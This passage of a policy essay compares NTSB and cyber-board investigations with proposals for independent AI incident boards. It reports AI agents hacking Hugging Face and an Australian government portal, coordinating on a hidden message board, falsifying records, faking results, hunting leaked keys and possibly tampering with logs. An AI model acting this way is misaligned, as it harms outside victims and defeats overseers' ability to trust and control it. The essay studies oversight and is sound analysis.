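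The proposal's closest equivalent to those rechecks is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, then fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation for serious violations. This would also work for incident investigations, as long as the company had to give the second team the same evidence.

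Many of the people behind the proposal have a stake in it. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work from compulsory audits, and of the AI Underwriting Company, although listed contributors do not necessarily agree with every claim. But they also acknowledge, against their own interest, that evaluators may feel pressure to soften their conclusions to keep their access.

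Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. In the second half of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic still chose the outsiders who examined their most serious incidents.

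## The US transport accident board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. Congress gave it this job, so when an airliner crashes, the airline and the manufacturer don't choose the investigator. The board has also investigated several crashes of cars that were driving themselves. But it has few staff and relies on the companies under investigation for much of its technical knowledge.

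### From the first call to the final vote

eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, which contains the current rules, requires aircraft operators to notify the board immediately of any accident. They must also report certain serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a landing on a taxiway or a cockpit warning that the pilot had to obey to avoid another aircraft. The board therefore learns of many near misses. Operators must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and any internal memos about the event until the board takes them or no longer needs them. These rules cover only aircraft, and the board chooses which road crashes to investigate.

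An NTSB employee called the investigator-in-charge runs the inquiry and divides the work among groups, each led by another employee. The board then invites organisations to join as "parties" if their staff, products or activities were involved and they can supply technical experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, is automatically a party to air accident investigations. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a party can't send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. Where practicable, it must also avoid sending anyone directly involved in the accident.

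The parties' experts help collect evidence and record it in notes that the whole group signs. On joining, they sign NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids them to withhold relevant information. If a company reviews its own conduct after the accident, it must give the board the findings. A party company may not comment publicly on the likely cause until the board has adopted its final report.

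Each group leader writes a factual report. The parties check it for accuracy, and the board puts it in a public file called the docket. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that parties take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They can propose findings, but these also go into the docket, so anyone can compare what a manufacturer proposed with what the board concluded. Outsiders have no such record of the comments OpenAI made on METR and Redwood's drafts.

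NTSB staff analyse the evidence and draft the report. In major cases, the board's five members then vote on the probable cause, the recommendations and any changes to the draft (NTSB, 2024). They vote at a public meeting, where the parties may not address them. In other cases, a senior official approves the report.

The board can't regulate anyone or punish a company that ignores its advice. It had issued 15,682 safety recommendations by September 2025, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), but after issuing one it can only follow up and argue for it in public.

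### Legal protections

Congress created the board in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and separated the two in 1974. The separation matters because the department contains the agencies that regulate planes, trains and cars, and the board sometimes has to say that a regulator contributed to an accident.

The president appoints the five members with the Senate's consent. Under the U.S. Code's *General organization*, they serve five-year terms, no more than three may come from one party, and at least three must have relevant technical expertise. The president may remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

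The board's investigators can subpoena documents and testimony, and a federal court can enforce the subpoenas. They have first access to the evidence and decide how and when anyone tests it. They can publish a company's trade secrets if needed to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause, with at least ten days' notice to the company. Anthropic, by contrast, could redact most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment.

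Federal law also bars the use of any part of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This should make companies and witnesses more willing to help, because a jury can't be shown the board's damaging conclusions. Courts apply the rule. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge excluded the board's report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. But lawyers can still obtain and use the underlying facts, so companies still have a financial reason to care which facts the investigators record.

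The table compares these arrangements with the terms on which METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack.

| Point of influence | NTSB investigation | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Aircraft operators must report at once, but the board selects road crashes | OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily |
| Scope | The board decides, and can examine companies and regulators | OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions |
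| Choice of investigator | Government employees lead, and the board picks the parties | OpenAI invited the investigators |
| Access to evidence | Subpoenas, first access and control of testing | OpenAI decided what to provide |
| Causal explanation | Staff analyse the evidence without the parties, and members may vote | OpenAI alone explained the role of training |
| Wording and release | Parties check the facts, and the board decides what to publish | OpenAI commented on drafts and could redact |

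### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The board made Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department parties to the investigation. It adopted its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), twenty months after the crash.

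Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the investigators found that the software's design had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and left that to the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had disabled it whenever its system was driving.

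The board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber also had no adequate measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator had made the same trip 73 times without trouble. Uber had a camera pointed at her but rarely reviewed such footage. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The investigators learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, most of them minor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

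Unlike the firms that Cruise hired, the board made Uber's safety practices central to its investigation. Uber's engineers helped establish the facts. The board also criticised Arizona, another party to the investigation, for insufficient oversight, and recommended that NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, require companies to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary.

The board listed the causes in an order that favours Uber. It put the distraction of the operator, an Uber employee, first and the company's decisions, which had made that distraction likely, second. The operator had no technical experts to offer and was not a party, so nobody in the investigating groups represented her. But the board published enough detail for readers to rank the causes differently. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, did something similar in a separate statement, where he called the crash "predictable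 and avoidable".

The case also shows how parties with different interests can check one another's claims. Volvo had an interest in showing that its braking system would have worked, while Uber had an interest in defending its decision to turn it off. Landsberg concluded that Volvo's system had been better able to detect a pedestrian that night. Uber told the board that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, a claim that suited Uber but also made its old software look worse.

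### Tesla's removal in 2018

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla became a party to the investigation. Within a week it had published its own account, which said that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, had been on. It also said that Huang had received several warnings to hold the wheel earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. In April Tesla told reporters that he had not been paying attention.

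The board removed Tesla from the investigation on 12 April for releasing information that investigators had not yet checked. Tesla said it had already withdrawn because the rules would have stopped it from telling the public about Autopilot for a year or more.

The board's preliminary report, published that June, made Tesla's account look selective. The warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the last three seconds, the car accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph without braking or trying to steer away. Tesla's statements about the warnings were accurate, but they could easily lead readers to think Huang had ignored an alarm just before he died.

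In February 2020 the board concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations. Huang had not reacted, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The board also found that Tesla's ineffective method of checking whether drivers were paying attention had contributed to the crash. Tesla's account was therefore largely right about Huang, but it omitted the company's own part in the crash.

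Removal was a limited punishment. Tesla lost its place in the investigation and its early access to the evidence, but it stayed a party to other NTSB cases, and the board could still demand its data. Manufacturers usually want to be parties because they can correct mistakes and learn quickly what to fix. In 2024 the board gave Boeing a milder penalty for discussing an unfinished investigation with reporters. Boeing remained a party but lost access to the investigators' information.

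The Mountain View case also showed that the board can do little about a company that ignores it. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the board had asked Tesla and five other carmakers to stop drivers from using such systems in conditions the systems were not designed for. Tesla was the only one of the six that had not replied by the 2020 meeting.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

The board's current Tesla investigation has so far favoured the company. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 travelling at more than 70 mph crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver told police that he had been using Tesla's self-driving software. In a preliminary report on 15 July, the board found that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). This agreed with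 local law enforcement's findings (McClenagan, 2026, *Preliminary NTSB findings*).

An investigator with no stake in the outcome can clear a company far more convincingly than the company can. Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026) pointed out that the findings supported Tesla's argument that the driver had caused the crash. Readers would have had good reason to discount that argument from Tesla alone, because the company was preparing to sell cars without steering wheels or pedals. The driver also had a stake. ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) noted that Avila's family was suing both the driver and Tesla.

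The report does not settle the matter, because the board has not yet determined a probable cause, and the fact that the driver pressed the pedal does not explain why he did. NHTSA is investigating the crash separately.

### Dependence on manufacturers' experts

The most serious objection to the party system is that the experts who help establish the facts often work for the company most likely to be sued. Kreindler's *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial* calls this a conflict of interest. Kreindler is a law firm that represents crash victims, so it has a stake in weakening the manufacturers' position, but its description is accurate. Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* reports that the board keeps victims' lawyers out of the investigating groups, and that courts have upheld this even though dismantling an engine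 can destroy evidence. The manufacturer's engineers may therefore be present when investigators open the engine, without anyone there to represent the victims.

The investigation into the explosion of TWA Flight 800 shows how evidence held by a manufacturer can reach the board late. The Boeing 747 blew up off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board, and investigators soon suspected that heat had made the vapour in its centre fuel tank explosive. Boeing had studied heating in that tank in 1980 for a military version of the plane, but the board did not receive the study until 1999. Boeing may have overlooked it because it was military work. Either way, the investigators did not know the study existed, so the board's subpoena power was little help in getting it.

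RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the board's methods in 1999. It warned that the party system could be unreliable in complex accidents, where the potential liability is large and parties may be pursuing interests other than safety. RAND recommended that the board rely less on the parties and more on independent experts, from universities and government laboratories, for example. It also found the staff badly overworked. The board had commissioned the review and stood to benefit from a finding that it needed more resources, but not from criticism of the party system, so that criticism deserves more weight.

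The board replies that nobody else knows enough about these machines. It had 416 employees in September 2025 and takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year, so it could not employ specialists in every aircraft and vehicle. It has also repeatedly reached conclusions that hurt the companies helping it. In 2000 it found that the 747's design, which placed sources of heat under the fuel tank, had contributed to the TWA explosion. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024, the board determined that four critical bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

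These cases show that manufacturers don't control the outcome of investigations, but they may still influence it by withholding documents that investigators never learn about. The best protection is probably to involve parties with opposing interests. An air crash may involve an airline, an aircraft manufacturer, an engine manufacturer and a pilots' union, and each has reason to expose the others' mistakes. In AI, one company often designs, trains and runs the system and keeps the logs, so an investigator would have fewer opposing parties to draw on.

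### Slow reports

The board tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The Tempe report took 20 months, the Mountain View report 23 and the TWA report four years. By the time the board explained the Tempe crash, Uber had already changed its software, put a second operator back in its cars and made Volvo's emergency braking available again. An AI company could replace the model responsible for an incident several times in that period.

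The board also publishes information before its final report. Its preliminary findings on the Katy crash appeared after 26 days, and it can issue urgent recommendations whenever it finds a danger. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. By March the board had recommended urgent changes to the airspace, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. The board finished that investigation about a year after the collision. Such warnings don't have to wait for the slower work of explaining the causes. But the parties must keep quiet in the meantime, and Tesla had a point that this can leave the public waiting a long time for information about a product that is still on the road.

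### Presidents and board members

Members' fixed terms have recently protected them less than the law suggests. President Trump removed Alvin Brown, the board's vice chairman, in 2025, and Brown sued. In March 2026, while Brown's lawsuit was pending, the White House removed a second member, Todd Inman, according to AIN's *Another NTSB Board Member Prematurely Dismissed Without Explanation* (2026).

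Three days after firing Inman, the White House said it had done so because it had received reports of drinking on the job and harassment of staff, according to Fortune (2026). Inman denied the allegations and said he would fight the decision. The allegations are unrelated to any accident finding and, if true, could meet the legal standard for removal. But members who can be fired before hearing the reasons are less free to offend a president or the president's allies. The board also needs three members for a quorum, so a president could stop it from voting by removing enough members without replacing them.

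The staff provide some protection against this, because they gather the evidence and draft the reports no matter who sits on the board. Much of what they find goes into the public docket, so if members voted for a probable cause that suited the president but did not fit the evidence, outsiders could check it against the docket. Neither the staff nor the docket would help if the members chose not to investigate a road crash.

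## The Cyber Safety Review Board and plans for an AI equivalent

The United States has already tried to adapt the NTSB's model to computer security. In late 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had entered federal agencies through software from SolarWinds. President Biden responded in May 2021 by ordering the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board. Senator Gary Peters, who chaired a Senate hearing on the board in January 2024, compared its role in cyber intrusions to the NTSB's role in plane, car and rail accidents. The board started work in February 2022 and published three reviews before the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. In one review, the board corrected a company's own explanation of an incident.

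### Officials and executives on the same board

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the board had 15 members, some of whom worked full-time in the private sector. The others were officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. Robert Silvers, a senior DHS official, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy. The first members also included employees of Microsoft, Verizon and the security firm Palo Alto Networks.

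This arrangement let the government draw on people who understood how large networks fail, without spending years hiring and training them. Members with a conflict of interest had to recuse themselves from the review. But recusal is awkward in an industry with a few dominant companies, because most experts work for the company under review or for one of its competitors, suppliers or customers. If they all step aside, the board loses much of its expertise.

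The board could not subpoena documents or witnesses, so it depended on companies agreeing to help. It also did not fully control its agenda, because the president or the homeland security secretary could assign it cases.

The Board's first two subjects were fairly safe. In July 2022 it reported on a serious flaw in Log4j, a free piece of software maintained by volunteers and used by thousands of companies. A year later it reported on Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies with simple tricks such as taking over employees' phone numbers. Both reports recommended changes across the industry, and neither mainly blamed one powerful company.

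### The Microsoft review

The Cyber Safety Review Board's third review examined an intrusion in May and June 2023, when hackers whom the board linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital passes that show a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its systems made the forged passes work on government accounts too. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

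In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and succeeded because of a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. It called the company's security culture inadequate, much as the NTSB had described Uber's safety culture after the Tempe crash.

The board also criticised Microsoft's own incident analysis. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote in a blog post that the hackers had probably got the key from a saved copy of a crashed system's memory, which they reached through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no evidence that this copy contained the key, and it did not know how the hackers had got it. In November it acknowledged to the board that the post was inaccurate, but it left the post uncorrected for customers for about four more months. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, after the board had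 repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

Competitors' influence probably doesn't explain the board's harshness. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and left it in 2020, served as acting deputy chair for this review in place of Adkins, though the private members still came from an industry in which many firms compete with Microsoft. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, which a company has little reason to do if the criticism comes from biased rivals.

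The board did all this without subpoenas because Microsoft cooperated. Refusing would have put Microsoft's large software sales to the government at risk, and it might not have hidden much, because some of the victims were federal agencies with their own records. An AI company would have less reason to help if it had few government contracts and its victims could not tell which model attacked them.

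The board took about eight months to review the Microsoft case, less than the NTSB usually takes to investigate a crash. That timeline also counters an early objection. *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*, from the R Street Institute, quotes the institute's policy director, Tatyana Bolton, who thought that "the timelines alone" would make such a body almost impossible.

### SolarWinds and the dismissal

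Biden's order told the board to review the SolarWinds attack first, but it never did, as ProPublica reported in 2024. DHS said others had already studied the attack closely. ProPublica argued that a proper review could have exposed, years before the 2023 intrusion, weaknesses in Microsoft's products that the SolarWinds hackers had also exploited. There is no proof that the board's industry members steered it away from the subject, but that suspicion was always going to be hard to dispel when Microsoft and its competitors had seats on the board and officials chose its cases.

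The Biden administration wanted to make the board permanent. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have put it into law, but Congress didn't pass it. According to The Washington Times, DHS also wanted the board's members to have subpoena power. Subpoena power would have worsened the membership problem, since an executive at one technology company could have helped force another company to hand over its records. It would be safer to give that power to officials or full-time staff.

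The board therefore still depended on a presidential order when the administration changed. On 20 January 2025, the acting homeland security secretary ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including the board's. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that four Democratic senators later asked the department to bring the board back. Because the dismissal covered every committee, it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to stop a particular finding. But it stopped the investigation without anyone having to give a reason specific to the board.

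### Bills for an AI board

Members of both parties now want a successor that also covers AI. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on their bill on 18 November, during a series of technology outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between technology providers and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Bipartisan support would be valuable because the last board did not survive a change of president. But it would not make a new board's findings credible unless the law also gave the board access to evidence and kept people with a stake out of its decisions.

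Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, had proposed a separate Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in September. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes a body that closely resembles the NTSB. With the Senate's consent, the president would appoint five members to five-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. It would not assign legal fault or liability, and it would work separately from regulators' enforcement cases.

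Markey's board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also review near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. These terms might cover the Hugging Face attack, because the US government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector. But a company could dispute whether a site for sharing AI models qualifies. The terms would not cover a flattering chatbot that harms its users' mental health, so such a board would have had no reason to examine GPT-4o.

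In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which would create an AI Risk Board closer to the old cyber board. Its members would be government appointees and outside experts, some affiliated with AI developers and some not. Reserving places for unaffiliated experts is an improvement. But an affiliated member would still have a stake in every case, because a finding about one developer affects its competitors and may set a standard that all developers have to meet.

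Congress does not seem close to agreement. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that on 2 December House Democrats signalled they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. White likewise reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members suggested current legislation might be enough.

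### What the law requires companies to report

Existing laws on AI incidents require companies to report some events, but mostly very serious ones.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
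| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same kinds of event | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office |

California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Under the state's law, SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring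 more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and the attack caused no harm on that scale.

The category for deception fits better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents had used a hidden message board, and some had falsified parts of their records. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. The company makes that judgement first, so the state may never hear about a borderline case that the company decides not to report.

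The European threshold is also high, but OpenAI has reported incidents that may fall below it. GovAI notes that the company notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over and filled with messages. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identified a breach of fundamental rights law. The Commission confirmed in September that it was examining the report, but did not say when it had received it or which provision it was filed under.

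Hennis writes for a firm that sells training in AI rules, so he has some interest in making them seem complicated, but he usefully points out that the AI Act does not mention near misses. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that OpenAI signed in 2025, mentions them as something companies should consider when they reassess their own risks. Companies that have signed the Code should therefore already be collecting information about near misses, but they need not send it to anyone.

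Neither California nor the EU requires an independent investigation of a reported incident. Regulators in both places can learn of one and still depend on the company to explain why it happened.

### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. In one, models in training used an internal software repository to exchange answers. In another, a model searched public code for other people's leaked access keys, then made up earnings data when it could not find what a user had asked for. Kai Chen, an OpenAI researcher, told Fried and Sabin (*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026) that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

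OpenAI announced a new procedure at the same time. Any employee can flag an incident, and can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosing it. OpenAI promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. It gave itself longer for complex cases, which would generally involve third parties. These deadlines are an improvement on having none, but they are weakest for cases with an outside victim, who needs the information most, and OpenAI decides which cases are complex.

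In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by the Australian government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the company first notified the government on 10 September, by writing to a general inbox (Johnson, citing the BBC). OpenAI publicly confirmed the breach about two weeks later.

Other companies' agents have misbehaved too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, such as by faking results and hiding what they had done. METR could count them because four companies had given it non-public information. The true number could be much higher, since a company can share only the incidents it has noticed.

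### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's first two recommendations would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's incidents began in internal evaluations, so laws that focus on harm from released products would miss many of the most informative cases.

The reporting deadline matters as much as the scope. OpenAI discovered the internal break-in on 4 July. If the law had treated it as a near miss and required a report within 72 hours, the report would have been due on about 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. A 15-day deadline would have fallen more than a week after they got in. Even a prompt report would have helped only if someone at the regulator had read it and asked why the tests were resuming.

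The third recommendation is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, but "sufficiently serious" will be hard to define. A definition based on deaths or dollars would exclude most near misses, while a vaguer one would let a company argue that its own case did not qualify. It would be better for the investigating body to choose cases from all the reports it receives, including some that look minor.

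In its fourth and fifth recommendations, GovAI calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it, and for rules on what data developers must keep. Hugging Face could not identify the model that attacked it. A developer could, for example, attach an identifier to its agents' internet traffic, though an agent that had escaped its controls might remove it. Logs can also be unreliable, because such an agent might tamper with them. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as other critical security systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

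Some members of Congress have proposed similar rules. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would make companies report certain incidents to DHS and preserve forensic records, including model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Its triggers include at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model trying to hide its abilities or evade shutdown. The last trigger could apply before anyone was hurt, so it is more useful than the first two for learning from near misses.

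GovAI's sixth recommendation is to trial safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. The seventh would require developers to plan how to fix a failure, have someone check that they fixed it, and share the lessons across the industry. A duty to carry out the fixes would go further than the NTSB's powers.

### METR's list of questions and access

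METR published a more detailed proposal on 28 July, the day before it signed its agreement with OpenAI. The proposal divides an investigation into two parts, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In the first, investigators would establish what happened: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, and how the models' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In the second, investigators would look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would address its cause.

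To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and see whether it misbehaves again in similar situations. They would need interviews with staff and either complete transcripts or the test environments themselves. They would also use an AI model to search the training data for similar incidents. This could show, for instance, whether a model had often broken rules during training and been rewarded for it.

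For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers retrain a model without some of its original data and see how its behaviour changes. If the model stops attacking other systems once they remove the exercises that rewarded cheating, those exercises probably contributed to the attacks. These tests are about the closest an AI investigation can get to the second set of measurements that made the Gujarat audits so informative. But retraining a leading model is very expensive, and a test on a smaller model might not show the same effect.

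OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to answer most of the questions in the first part and almost none in the second. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. That is sensible as long as the full investigation follows. Otherwise a company can agree to the narrower one, announce that outsiders have investigated, and never allow the full one.

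Like the investigation of OpenAI, the list covers models more fully than the people in charge of them. An AI board would need investigators who understand organisations, as the NTSB's investigators did in the Uber case, as well as investigators who understand how models are trained.

METR has a stake in its proposal because it would be an obvious candidate to do the work. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, partly for investigating AI incidents. But its list shows the limits of its own investigation of OpenAI.

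### Objections to an AI board

Companies may be less honest if their admissions end up in court. This is a reasonable worry, since the states suing OpenAI have quoted its own account of the Hugging Face incident against it. A safe harbour could reduce the penalty for reporting mistakes that a company discovers late, and a law could keep a board's conclusions out of lawsuits, as the law already does for the NTSB. The EU's Code of Practice goes less far, stating only as a principle that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". A court or regulator could still hold the company responsible for what it reported.

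An overly generous safe harbour would let a company escape liability for a serious harm by being the first to describe it. The safe harbour should therefore protect the act of reporting, not the conduct that caused the incident, and a company should lose the protection if its report is false or omits something important. Cruise would not have qualified, because it omitted the dragging from its first two reports to NHTSA. The Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* describes a Republican bill that would require developers to report incidents to the Department of Commerce and includes provisions on good-faith early reporting, so the idea has some support among people associated with both parties.

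Trade secrets are easier to handle, because an investigator can read them without publishing them. An AI board could decide for itself what to cut, as the NTSB does, and publish a description of what it left out.

Security is a harder problem, because a board that collected model weights, attack methods and lists of unfixed flaws would attract hackers and foreign governments. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached sensitive information. A government board would be a more tempting target than METR. Investigators could leave the weights on the company's premises and run the models there under their own control. They could also delay publishing a flaw until the company had fixed it or a set deadline had passed.

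The Microsoft review is the best evidence against the fear that industry members would capture a board, but it is only one case, and the missing SolarWinds review supports that fear. Full-time members who hold no shares in AI companies and accept no work from them for some years after leaving the board would be more credible. Company engineers could still explain their systems to the board, as they do for the NTSB, without voting on the cause. If the board includes part-time members from industry, it should at least publish who recused themselves from each case and why.

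These rules would make it harder to recruit from a field that is already small, and AI companies can pay far more than the government. But a board would not need its own experts in every specialism, because it could keep a small permanent staff and borrow academics or engineers from companies with no connection to the case. Investigators from aviation or medicine could lead the work on management and safety culture, which needs less knowledge of AI. Starting with a few cases a year would be better than taking on dozens and relying on companies for the analysis.

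No design fully protects a board from political control. Establishing the board in law, with fixed terms and limits on when a president can remove members, would prevent a repeat of January 2025, when a memo was enough to dismiss them. But the same protections have not stopped the White House from removing members of the NTSB. To make it harder to stop an investigation quietly, a law could also require the board to investigate any incident that meets set criteria, and require staff to publish the facts by a deadline even if the members cannot vote.

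State and European laws provide another safeguard, because a president cannot dismiss the officials who enforce them. Congress could weaken this safeguard by overriding state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act as it stood in July 2026, notes that the bill would have overridden incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill's sponsor has since revised it to preserve stronger state laws, according to Transformer.
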